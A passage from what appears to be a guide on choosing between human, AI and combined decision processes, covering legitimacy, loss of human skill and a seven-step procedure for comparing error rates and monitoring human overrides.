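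Legitimacy is harder to measure. Some students in the Cambridge-led marking project said they would feel cheated by an AI mark, and a more accurate AI might not change their minds. People affected by a decision can reasonably prefer a process they accept to one that makes slightly fewer mistakes. An organisation that relies on this argument should ask them whether they would rather a person decided, and should tell them the error rates when it asks. Their preference may change if they know, for example, that 35 more people in every 1,000 would get the wrong answer with a person deciding.

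These arrangements carry different risks of the loss of skill that researchers looked for among Polish endoscopists. Cabitza and colleagues rate full automation as the most likely to erode skill and leave an organisation dependent on the AI. Under routing, people keep practising but see only the hardest cases, which may distort their sense of what is normal. The tree preserves most practice, because everyone judges without help. A safeguard that takes less work is to have people judge a random 5% of all cases without seeing the AI's answer. This keeps them familiar with ordinary cases and supplies the independent judgements that every method in this section needs.

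### A procedure for choosing

1. Before looking at any results, write down what will count as a right answer, how much harm each kind of error does and what a human reading costs. List anything the law reserves for a person, and any factor, such as ethics in peer review, that people should judge whatever the statistics suggest.

2. Take a random sample of cases and have people judge them without seeing the AI's answers. Count the cases that both got right, that both got wrong, and that only one got right. In the example, only the AI is right on 135 of 1,000 and only the person on 85, a gap too large to put down to chance. With 200 cases the figures would be about 27 and 17, which chance could easily produce. Have a second person judge at least the disputed cases, and make separate counts for any group that the process might treat unfairly.

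3. Use those counts to estimate the errors and readings under each arrangement, including the AI alone with an adjusted threshold. If people are almost never right where the AI is wrong, adding them won't improve accuracy, and any case for including them has to rest on other grounds.

4. Start with the arrangement that has the lowest total cost. If responsibility, legitimacy or skill favours a different one, record how many extra errors and readings it is expected to bring, and who accepted them.

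5. Test the choice on live cases, assigned at random to the old process or the new one, because people may behave differently once their decisions count. With 1,000 cases in each group, a trial would detect the difference between 895 and 930 correct decisions about four times in five. Record people's own answers before they see the AI's wherever the design allows it.

6. After adoption, keep finding out the right answer for a random sample of finished cases, including those on which the person and the AI agreed. If people can override the AI, calculate *h* and *f*. This takes patience. A sample of 500 cases contains only about 50 AI errors, so an estimate that people correct 40% of them could be off by 14 percentage points either way.

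7. Decide in advance what will reopen the choice. A new model, new staff, a different mix of cases or a change in the cost of errors should all do so, and so should a fall in *h*/*f* below the required ratio. After any of these changes, the organisation should repeat the second step before assuming that its reviewers still help. Someone should have the authority to restore the previous arrangement at once, and enough trained people to run it.
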